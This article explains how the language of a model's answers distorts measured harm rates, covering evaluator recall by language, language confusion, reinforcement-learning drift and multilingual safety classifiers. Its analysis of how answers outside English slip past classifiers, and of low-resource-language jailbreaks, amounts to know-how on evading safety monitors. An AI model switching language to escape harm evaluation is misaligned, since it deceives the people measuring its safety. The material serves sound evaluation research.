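# How the language of a model's answers can distort measurements of harm

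## What does a harm rate measure, and how can the language of the answer distort it?

A harm rate is the share of a language model's answers that an evaluator labels harmful. AI developers report harm rates in their safety evaluations, and researchers use them to compare models or check whether a change in training has made a model safer. When the requests are designed to get past a model's safety training, the harm rate is usually called the attack success rate.

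A harm rate depends on what the model wrote and on how accurately the evaluator classified it. Much of this classification is automatic, and most of the tools for it were built and tested on English text. But language models also answer in many other languages. Sometimes they answer wholly or partly in a language other than the one requested or expected, which is called output language switching.

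If a tool catches most harm in English but little in Hindi, a model that starts answering in Hindi will get a lower harm rate for the same conduct. The language of the answer is a confound, a factor that changes along with the thing under study and also affects the measurement, so its effect can be mistaken for a real difference. If the harm rate falls after a round of training that also changed which languages the model writes in, a developer cannot tell from the rate alone whether the training made the model less harmful.

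### How evaluators count harm

To measure a harm rate, researchers collect a model's answers to a set of requests, use an evaluator to label each answer, and count the labels. The crudest evaluator is refusal-phrase matching, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase. A safety classifier, or guard model, is trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. Human annotators do the same job more slowly and at greater cost.

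In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to draw harmful output from a model. To judge the output, 51% of the papers used classifiers, 46% used language-model judges, 18% used refusal-phrase matching and 17% used human annotation, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, so most of this literature counts output as harmful if a tool taken from earlier work flags it.

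*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the criterion for harm from the evaluator that applies it, which makes it easier to say when the evaluator is wrong. The criterion is what an expert would decide when applying a stated policy to the answer, and the evaluator is an imperfect stand-in for that expert. Two numbers describe how well the evaluator performs, though they mean little until the criterion is written down. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the evaluator flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags.

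Both vary a good deal even when everything is in English. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from two of Meta's Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the answers harmful, a rate of 4.6%. The table shows four of the evaluators, with percentages calculated from the study's counts. Llama Guard 3 is Meta's safety classifier, the HarmBench classifier belongs to a public benchmark of harmful requests, and OpenAI Moderation is OpenAI's content filter.

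| Evaluator | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Harmless answers flagged (of 992) | Recall | False-positive rate | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed nearly three quarters of the harmful answers, but its measured harm rate is closer to the human figure than Llama Guard's because its false positives happened to offset its misses. It has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses, and it wrongly flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. A rate that is roughly right only because errors cancel will go wrong when the mix of answers changes. These figures rest on one annotator's labels, so they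 are better for comparing evaluators with each other than for judging how accurate each one is.

### Three languages in one measurement

A phrase like "results in Korean" can refer to the language of the request, the answer, or the judge's instructions. These can all differ. For example, a Korean request may get an English answer, which a judge then scores using instructions written in Korean.

Models often answer in a different language from the request. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a web page to consult, and separately varied the language of the request, the page and the required answer. When they translated only the page, between 83% and 98% of the answers stayed in English, depending on the group of models. When they translated the request into Igbo or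 Swahili, the four smallest models still answered in English 71% of the time, compared with 22% for the four commercial models. A harm rate reported for Igbo from one of those small models would therefore mostly measure the harmfulness of its English answers.

Asking a model to answer in a particular language does not guarantee that it will. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had people check a sample of answers from small and medium-sized models, and only 61.4% of the answers were in the requested language.

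Of the three, the answer's language affects a harm rate most directly, because the evaluator labels the answer. It also seems to matter most to the answer's quality. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on every combination of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the source text and the response. Success varied much more with the language of the response than with that of the instruction or the source text. The tasks were harmless office-style ones, so the result applies to harm only by analogy.

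The language of the evaluator's instructions is easier to overlook, since nobody outside the study sees them. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had six low-cost models judge counselling dialogues against 12 criteria, each available in Korean and in English. Switching the language of a criterion changed a model's verdict in 10.8% of cases when the criterion was a plain affirmative sentence, and in 15% or slightly more when it contained a negation, a condition or an exception. In one case, a model correctly noted that a counsellor had summarised the conversation, but then returned "violated" for a Korean criterion that used a double negative to require that summary.

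*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) found almost no effect of this kind. Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each verdict directly instead of writing text, scored 89.4 on checking multiple-choice answers with English instructions and 89.2 with translated ones. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Han and Kim counted changed verdicts and had no human labels to check which verdict was right, while Liu and colleagues measured average accuracy, which barely moves if verdicts flip in both directions about equally often. Similarly, a harm rate shifts only when more verdicts flip in one direction than in the other. Neither study used criteria for harm, so it would be rash to assume that flips on such criteria cancel out.

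### The measured rate as a formula

The measured harm rate for answers in a single language includes both the harmful answers that the evaluator catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as the true harm rate times recall, plus the share of harmless answers times the false-positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. It also holds for a medical test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones.

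When the answers come in several languages, each language contributes in proportion to its share:

measured rate = Σᵢ sᵢ × [hᵢ × rᵢ + (1 − hᵢ) × fᵢ]

Here sᵢ is the share of answers in language i, hᵢ is the true harm rate among those answers, and rᵢ and fᵢ are the evaluator's recall and false-positive rate in that language. The true overall rate is Σᵢ sᵢ × hᵢ. The model determines s and h. If the evaluator's recall and false-positive rate differ between languages, a shift in s can change the measured rate even when the true rate stays the same.

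In an illustrative example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful. The evaluator has a recall of 0.90 in English and 0.40 in another language, L, and a false-positive rate of 0.02 in both. If every answer is in English, the evaluator flags 180 of the harmful answers and 16 of the 800 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 19.6%. If half of the harmful answers are in L instead and nothing else changes, the evaluator flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers in English, 40 of the 100 in L, and the same 16 harmless ones. The measured rate falls by about a quarter, to 14.6%, although the model still gave 200 harmful answers. How far recall really falls outside English depends on the classifier and the language.

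Only a tenth of the answers changed language in that example, but the size of the distortion depends on which ones. If the model had moved 100 answers to L regardless of content, about 20 of them would have been harmful and the measured rate would have fallen only to 18.6%. The distortion is largest when the answers that switch language are the harmful ones, so the number of switched answers is not enough to estimate it.

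The error can also raise the measured rate. Suppose 30% of all answers, harmful and harmless alike, move to a language where recall is still 0.90 but the false-positive rate is 0.20. The 700 answers left in English produce about 137 flags. The other 300 produce 54 correct flags and 48 false ones, so the measured rate rises to 23.9% and the model appears more dangerous, again with no change in harm.

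In a worse case, the measured rate stays the same. If every answer were in a language where the evaluator had a recall of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.145, it would flag 80 harmful answers and 116 harmless ones. The rate would still be 19.6%, as in English, but the evaluator would now miss 120 of the 200 harmful answers.

Real evaluators err in both directions. Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on the same multiple-choice answers across 23 languages. In low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models, Jev mostly erred by accepting incorrect answers that it had rejected in English, while Qwen3.8-27B, an openly released model doing the same job, mostly erred by rejecting correct ones. These verdicts concerned correctness, not harm, but they are evidence against assuming that evaluators simply miss problems outside English.

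A judge can be equally accurate on two sets of answers with the same true harm rate and still measure different rates for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of answers correctly for both, but the measured harm rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two languages instead of two systems.

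Reporting only one of the two error rates can also mislead. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if one reports only false positives. This is because an evaluator that flags hardly anything in a language raises few false alarms there. A very low harm rate deserves some suspicion for the same reason. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor commercial transaction agents, concludes that a near-zero rate from an evaluator with low recall is uninformative about the true rate.

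Evaluator errors also hide differences between languages. If an evaluator has the same recall and false-positive rate in two languages, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, so any imperfect evaluator shrinks it. Errors that differ by language can shrink it further. Yeom and colleagues saw this with an automated judge of multiple-choice answers. In the sample that people reviewed, the judge accepted 66% of the answers as correct, while the reviewers accepted 38%. Across the full set, accuracy was 0.198 higher on English questions than on Hindi ones when scored by the chosen option, but only 0.038 higher when scored by the judge's labels. Faulty translations in the test somewhat inflate the 0.198 gap, but the judge's labels would still have hidden most of any real gap.

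Anyone who knows an evaluator's recall and false-positive rate can solve the formula for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this correction.

The true harm rate can also differ between languages, so a change in the measured rate is not necessarily an artefact. When Nawal and colleagues required answers in the language of the page instead of English, the harm rate in the four commercial models rose from 50.3% to 57.4% on matched cases. They then translated the non-English answers into English and had the same judge score them again. The rate was 56.3%, so most of the increase remained after translation and probably reflects what the models wrote.

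### When a failed answer counts as safe

Even an evaluator with perfect recall and no false positives would leave a problem, because an answer can be "not harmful" for two different reasons. The model may have refused the request because it was harmful, or it may have failed because it misunderstood the request or could not write a usable reply.

Suppose a model complies with 200 of 1,000 harmful requests in English, and in a second language it misunderstands half of those 200. A perfect evaluator would report a harm rate of 20% in English and 10% in the second language, even though the model refused no more requests in the second language than in English.

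*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) put harmful requests to a range of models in English and in African languages, and sorted the answers into jailbroken, refused and deflected. The deflected label identifies answers that neither help nor refuse, typically because the model did not understand the request.

| Average over the models | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.8% | 78.1% | 6.1% |
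| Six African languages | 17.2% | 62.7% | 20.1% |

Safety training carries over less well than the 1.4-percentage-point difference in harm rate between the languages suggests. Refusals fell by more than 15 points, and failed answers replaced most of them. The split between refusals, failed answers and harmful answers is approximate, because a language-model judge assigned the labels and agreed with native speakers on only 65% of the answers they checked.

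The difference between a refusal and a failed answer matters because a model learns to refuse, while the protection from a failure may disappear when the next version understands the language better. In TukaBench, on requests written for African settings and put in Amharic, failed answers fell from about 50% with Grok-3 to 27% with its successor, Grok-4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, recommends reporting how often a model understood the request alongside any rate of harm or refusal.

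Studies do not always report how many answers were invalid, even when they collect that number. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), the judge labelled answers safe, unsafe or invalid, but the study reports only the unsafe rate.

A failed answer can lower or raise the measured harm rate, depending on the evaluator. A judge that looks for usable harmful content will count it as safe. Refusal-phrase matching will count it as harmful, since a confused answer contains no refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on requests translated into low-resource languages. Refusal-phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, while a language-model judge gave 2.7%. Of 50 answers they looked through from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

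The boundary between refusing and failing is uncertain. Some models decline because, they say, they cannot handle the language, which counts as a failure under the definition used here because the harm was not the reason. Vague, generic answers are harder to classify, since a model may be vague on purpose to withhold help. Nawal and colleagues audited 200 non-harmful answers that small models had given when instructed to write in Chinese or Hindi. An automated judge classed 40% as refusals and 51.5% as failures, including generic answers. Not counting generic answers as failures lowered that share to 34.5%.

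## When do models write in a language nobody asked for?

The language of the answers can distort a comparison of harm rates only if it differs between the models or versions being compared, and it often does, even without an attacker. Some widely used open models of 2024 answered most non-English requests at least partly in English, while the best commercial models of the time nearly always answered in the user's language. Newer models that reason step by step mix languages more, but mainly in their reasoning rather than in the final answer.

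### Measuring language confusion

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "language confusion" for a model's failure to write in the language its user wants. The whole answer, a few lines, or a single word may be in the wrong language. The term does not cover ordinary code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one text, as when a Japanese text contains the English abbreviation "AI".

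Their benchmark covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of its prompts, the user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same language without saying so. In another 4,500, an English prompt asks for an answer in a different language. fastText, a language identification tool, labels the language of each line of the answer. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language. Among the answers that pass this test, the word-level pass rate is the share that also contain no stray foreign words.

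The word-level rate can be high even when a model usually answers in the wrong language. If a model answers one Arabic prompt in Arabic and 99 in English, its word-level rate is 100%, because the calculation excludes the 99 English answers. Marchisio and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is about 2% here.

Both tests miss some switching. The line test skips lines of four words or fewer. The word test looks for English words only when the language uses a non-Latin script. In Latin-script languages such as Spanish, it looks for characters from another script, so an English word in a Spanish sentence passes. An answer with one stray line also lowers the pass rate as much as an answer written entirely in English. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) describes these rates as binary and proposes a measure based on entropy instead.

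The table gives line-level pass rates for five of the models. Cohere, whose researchers ran the study, makes Command R+.

| Model | Prompt and answer in the same language | English prompt, answer in another language | Complex English prompt, answer in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% | 67.7% |
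| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 82.1% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% | 89.6% |

Much of the wrong-language output in the Llama models came from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On prompts in six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, the untuned Llama 3 70B had a line-level pass rate of 94.7% and the tuned version 12.1%. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that the tuning data was mostly English, and they tested the effect of such data on an untuned Command R model. Tuning it on English instructions alone lowered its pass rate on same-language prompts from 86.2% to 77.8%. When a tenth of the data was in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%.

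Chance also matters, because a model usually picks each next token (a word or part of a word) at random from the most likely candidates. In 15 Chinese answers, Command R had an average of 3.6 candidates where it switched to English and 1.6 elsewhere. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, from 0 to 1 cut Command R's word-level pass rate from 97% to below 87%. Two harm evaluations of the same model can therefore collect different mixtures of languages because they used different temperatures.

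### Why an English-centred model falls back on English

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B, a small model that often switches language. In each answer that went wrong, they replaced the first token in the wrong language with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model had produced. The average line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. Much of the switching therefore depends on a single token, after which the model tends to continue in that token's language.

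They then used TunedLens, a tool that estimates which next token each layer of the network favours. English tokens dominated in the early and middle layers, even when the answer ended up in the right language. In those answers, tokens of the right language overtook the English ones in the last few layers, which did not happen when the model switched languages. English seems to be this model's default, and to write in Turkish or Arabic it has to convert from English in the late layers, which sometimes fails.

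Nie and colleagues also traced the failure to individual neurons. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the probability of the wrong-language token, and picked the 100 neurons whose scores fell most in the multilingually tuned version. Switching these off raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78%, averaged over 14 languages, with little effect on two tests of general ability. Switching off the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important made no difference, so the gain depended on which neurons were switched off. Even with the gain, Korean reached only 40%, while the multilingually tuned version reached about 98% overall.

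### The Claude Opus 4.6 case

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that earlier versions of the model sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompts were entirely in English. A failed conversion out of English cannot explain these switches. In the card's example, an early version replied in Russian to a user who was awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and who wrote that they felt like dying.

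Something before the word "vodka" in the message seems to have led the model to answer in Russian. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that describes a model's internal activations in words. At the earlier word "next", the tool already described the text as opening with Russian, and a separate internal feature associated with Russia became active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler check in which the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian.

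The researchers examined five transcripts in which the model switched languages, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They searched the descriptions of the model's activations for the names of languages. In each transcript, the name of the new language appeared long before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

Such descriptions are not reliable on their own. A natural language autoencoder, the tool in the later paper, consists of one model that turns an activation into text and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a true description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that the tool sometimes invents details. The researchers therefore used the descriptions to form a hypothesis to check elsewhere.

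The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data, in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the user's "real" language from hints and answer in it. They later found training data matching this description. Anthropic's summary calls this data the cause, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that it corroborated their hypothesis. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would be a stronger test.

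The five transcripts are not evidence of how often the model switched languages, because the researchers chose them for the switch. Anthropic attributes the behaviour only to earlier versions. But the case is directly relevant to harm rates, because safety evaluations include prompts like a message from a suicidal user. The model's guess about the user determined the language of its answer, so the switched answers would not have been a random sample.

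### How reinforcement learning changes the language of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and the basic reward is for a correct final answer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a chain of thought. DeepSeek-AI attributes this to the base model's training text, in which those two languages were prominent.

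A reward that ignores language can still change it, because of how the training works. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method that DeepSeek-AI used, the model makes several attempts at each question. Each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and its advantage Aᵢ measures how it did relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

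Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Korean question, six in Korean and two in English, and that one Korean attempt and both English ones are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The average advantage is 1.29 for the English attempts and −0.43 for the Korean ones. The update therefore favours English, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

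*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports this effect in small models and calls it cross-lingual collapse. The researchers translated grade-school mathematics problems into five languages and used them to train three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with GRPO. The table shows five of the 15 model-language combinations, with starting values calculated from the reported changes.

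| Model and language | Accuracy, before → after | Words in that language, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Japanese | 56.0% → 62.6% | 97.0% → 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Korean | 38.7% → 42.2% | 96.7% → 94.3% |

Accuracy rose most when the models switched to English, probably because they had learned to solve the problems in English rather than to reason better in Korean or Thai. But Llama's accuracy in Thai rose 16 points while it still wrote 84% of its words in Thai.

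Harder training problems could cause the collapse. Qwen kept writing in Korean when it trained only on grade-school problems, but when the researchers added harder ones, the share of Korean words on the grade-school test fell from 94.0% to 14.5%. The model trained with the harder problems also used less Korean outside mathematics. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, it wrote 23.4% of its words in Korean, compared with 71.6% for the model trained without them. A developer could therefore change a model's output language just by adding harder mathematics to its training.

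In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in larger Chinese-English models, though with much less foreign text. The base model Qwen2.5-32B switched language at least once on 14.8% of Chinese mathematics problems, its instruction-tuned version on 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same series, on 77.4%. But only 4.3% of the reasoning model's tokens were in a language other than Chinese. Many of the switches were short, such as an English technical term in a Chinese sentence.

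Li and colleagues also checked the mechanism at successive stages of another model's reinforcement learning. Language mixing increased during training. Within a group of attempts at the same problem, the mixed-language ones did better than those in a single language, and GRPO reinforces attempts that do better than others in their group.

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps by blocking QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English when the prompt was in Chinese. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, which they attributed to the model being stronger in Chinese on that material. Blocking tokens also makes a model write differently from how it learned to in training, so some of the 5.6-point drop may come from that disruption rather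 than from losing a benefit of English.

Most harm evaluators read only the final answer, which switches languages less than the reasoning does. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave a range of reasoning models logic puzzles and exam questions in up to 15 languages. The models mixed languages in their reasoning, more so on harder problems, but tended to give the final answer in the language of the prompt. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because training usually rewards the final answer and doesn't constrain the reasoning. An evaluator that also reads the reasoning will encounter more language switching. The model that DeepSeek-AI trained to score safety reads both because harmful content can appear in the reasoning too.

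Models can also learn to mix languages by imitating another model. Wang and colleagues compared three models before and after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and all three mixed languages more on average afterward.

### Rewarding a model for staying in one language

DeepSeek-AI dealt with the mixing by adding a language-consistency reward when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero:

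language-consistency reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

In the example of eight attempts at a Korean question, each attempt written wholly in Korean would earn an extra point. The correct Korean attempt would score 2, and the other seven, including the two correct English ones, would score 1. This pulls the model back towards Korean, but it can reduce accuracy because a correct English solution now scores no higher than a wrong Korean one. DeepSeek-AI found a slight loss in performance and kept the reward because it made the reasoning more readable. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that a similar reward almost completely prevented the collapse of Llama 3.2 3B from Ukrainian into English, also with a modest loss of accuracy.

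It is less clear how well the reward worked in DeepSeek-R1 itself. When Li and colleagues tested both models on Chinese problems, R1 switched language on 27.1% of them and R1-Zero on only 10.9%, the opposite of what one would expect. They suspect their sampling settings caused this. The result also depends on the measure. The reward counts words, so a model can score well on it and still use a few foreign words in many of its answers. By share of tokens, R1 did mix less, with 0.38% outside Chinese compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero.

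In the broadest test so far, *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages. A correct answer earned a bonus if the model reasoned in the rewarded language, which was either English or the language of the prompt. On prompts in the training languages, models reasoned in English in 90.7% of attempts when English was rewarded, and in the language of the prompt in 94.9% when that was rewarded.

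This control is limited because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally. Dobler and colleagues therefore rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only where the model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its attempts. Two of the models also still reasoned in the prompt's language in a few cases when they were rewarded for reasoning in English.

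Where both rewards worked, reasoning in English was more accurate by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The gap was wider for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or Chinese. It was mostly smaller than the losses in studies that imposed a language with little or no training in it, so training a model to reason in a language probably recovers part of the accuracy. These experiments show that an explicit reward can largely determine which language a model reasons in, though none of them rewarded a model for escaping a harm evaluator.

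### The direction of drift

Unless they are rewarded for using another language, models mostly switch to the languages that dominated their training. Wang and colleagues found that models mostly reasoned in the language of the prompt when it was English or Chinese, but often reasoned partly in English or Chinese when the prompt was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese. Between English and Chinese, models switch more readily to English. QwQ-32B-Preview switched language on 77.4% of Chinese problems but on only 0.6% of English ones. Deployed models can also switch to a dominant language in their final answers. The commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested in 2026 answered some Igbo and Swahili requests in English.

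The exceptions also trace back to training. Claude Opus 4.6 switched out of English apparently because of a fault in its training data. Some of Dobler and colleagues' models were trained to reason in a single language other than English. When the prompt was in a language absent from this training, they reasoned in the language they were trained in 51% of the time, in the prompt's language 35% and in English only 9%. For instance, a model trained to reason in Thai might reason in Thai about a question in Italian.

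When a model drifts towards English, it writes in the language that developers built most evaluators for. If an evaluator catches more harm in English, the drift will tend to raise the measured harm rate on non-English requests, and a developer who fixes the drift may see the rate fall even if the answers are no less harmful. Such a change can be abrupt. In tests by Marchisio and colleagues, Llama 3 70B answered none of the Korean prompts entirely in Korean, while Llama 3.1 70B answered all of them entirely in Korean.

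Those prompts were harmless, so this example of the effect on a harm rate is hypothetical. Suppose both versions gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of harmful Korean requests, with the older version always answering in English and the newer one always in Korean. With the error rates from the earlier example, in which recall fell from 0.90 in English to 0.40 in the other language, the measured harm rate would be 19.6% for the older version and 9.6% for the newer one. The newer version would appear about half as harmful, even though the only change was that it answered Korean requests in Korean.

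## How much harmful text do safety classifiers miss outside English?

The best recent safety classifiers catch nearly as much harm in answers written in Spanish, Arabic or Chinese as in English. Classifiers trained only on English labels do much worse in some languages, and even a multilingual classifier can miss several times as many harmful answers in a particular language. But most of this evidence comes from test sets translated from English, and results on subtle harm written by native speakers are less reassuring.

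### How a classifier learns what to flag

Developers usually build a safety classifier by further training a general language model on texts labelled safe or unsafe. In its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes gathering about 1.19 million requests and answers, some from people and some from models. The team labelled the unlabelled texts by combining votes from several of its larger models, using a small hand-labelled set as a reference. It then trained smaller models to output "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Other classifiers output a probability of harm and flag any text that scores above a threshold.

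Training a classifier on English examples draws a boundary through the model's internal representations of text. If the model represents an Arabic text much as it represents the same text in English, that boundary will also work in Arabic. How well it carries over depends on the underlying model. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) compared five classifiers on harmful requests in 18 languages. All five appear to have learned from English labels only, and all performed unevenly across languages. IBM's two Granite Guardian models did best overall, possibly because their underlying model was better at languages other than English.

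A classifier's threshold can also be wrong for a particular language. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier whose typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of implicitly hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese, but it flagged 42% of harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. The classifier was poor at distinguishing implicitly hateful sentences from harmless ones in any language, so the threshold mainly determined whether it missed more hateful sentences or flagged more harmless ones in each language.

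### Requests and answers

When a model switches the language of its answers, only a classifier's accuracy on answers is directly relevant. Many of the published results by language are for requests, and these can make the problem look worse than it is for answers.

In *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA researchers tested the company's older guard model, which was trained on English data, on the same set of requests and answers in nine languages. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. On requests, the guard's F1 fell from 86.3 in English to an average of 61.1 in the other eight languages. On answers, it fell only from 87.3 to 77.9. On a second benchmark, it fell by 28 points on requests and 8 on answers. One likely reason for the smaller drop on answers is that they tend to be longer,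 which gives the classifier more text to work with.

The largest drop in the NVIDIA study was on XSafety, a benchmark of requests. The English-trained guard caught 70% of harmful requests in English but only between 11% (Japanese) and 24% (Chinese) in six other languages. Some of that gap probably comes from the benchmark, because NVIDIA's newer multilingual guard also dropped, from 81% in English to between 47% and 50% in the other languages. The published recall and F1 scores also imply that only the English set contained harmless requests, so the English test was not equivalent to the others.

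Aya Red-teaming gives a cleaner comparison, because people wrote its harmful requests separately in each language. The older guard caught 81.5% of them in English, between 55% and 63% in Hindi, French and Spanish, and 27.9% in Arabic. The multilingual guard, built on the same underlying model, caught 90.2% in English and 93.7% in Arabic. The older guard therefore missed most of the Arabic requests largely because of its training data, since the same underlying model could learn to recognise them.

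### Results on answers

The most widely used multilingual test of how well classifiers label answers is PolyGuardPrompts. It contains 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages, and about 17% of the answers are harmful. The table shows F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. WildGuard has no dedicated multilingual support, while PolyGuard was trained on data in 17 languages. The scores count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful.

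| Classifier | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 |
| PolyGuard | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 78.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 77.2 |

WildGuard works almost as well in Spanish as in English but scores 30 points lower in Arabic, so an average over "non-English" languages would hide its main weakness. Llama Guard 4 scores lower than its predecessor in all five languages, and its score drops more outside English. Qwen3Guard's scores in the other languages stay within two points of its English score.

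### Why F1 cannot show whether harm is under-reported

WildGuard's 44.4 in Arabic could mean that it misses most of the harm or that it flags a lot of harmless text. These errors move the measured harm rate in opposite directions, but F1 treats them alike:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The number of answers that a classifier flags equals the number of harmful answers it catches divided by its precision. It follows that:

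measured harm rate = true harm rate × recall / precision

Two classifiers with the same F1 score of 0.72 can distort the measured harm rate in opposite directions. A recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9 give a measured rate two thirds of the true one, while a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 give a rate one and a half times the true one.

A classifier's F1 score doesn't show whether it overstates or understates the harm rate. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an English classifier with an F1 of 83.6 and a multilingual one with an F1 of 83.1, measured on different test sets. The English classifier has a recall of 80.5% and a precision of 84.1%, so it would understate the harm rate on its test sets by about 4%. The multilingual one has a recall of 92.5% and a precision of 75.5%, so it would overstate the rate on PolyGuardPrompts by about 23%.

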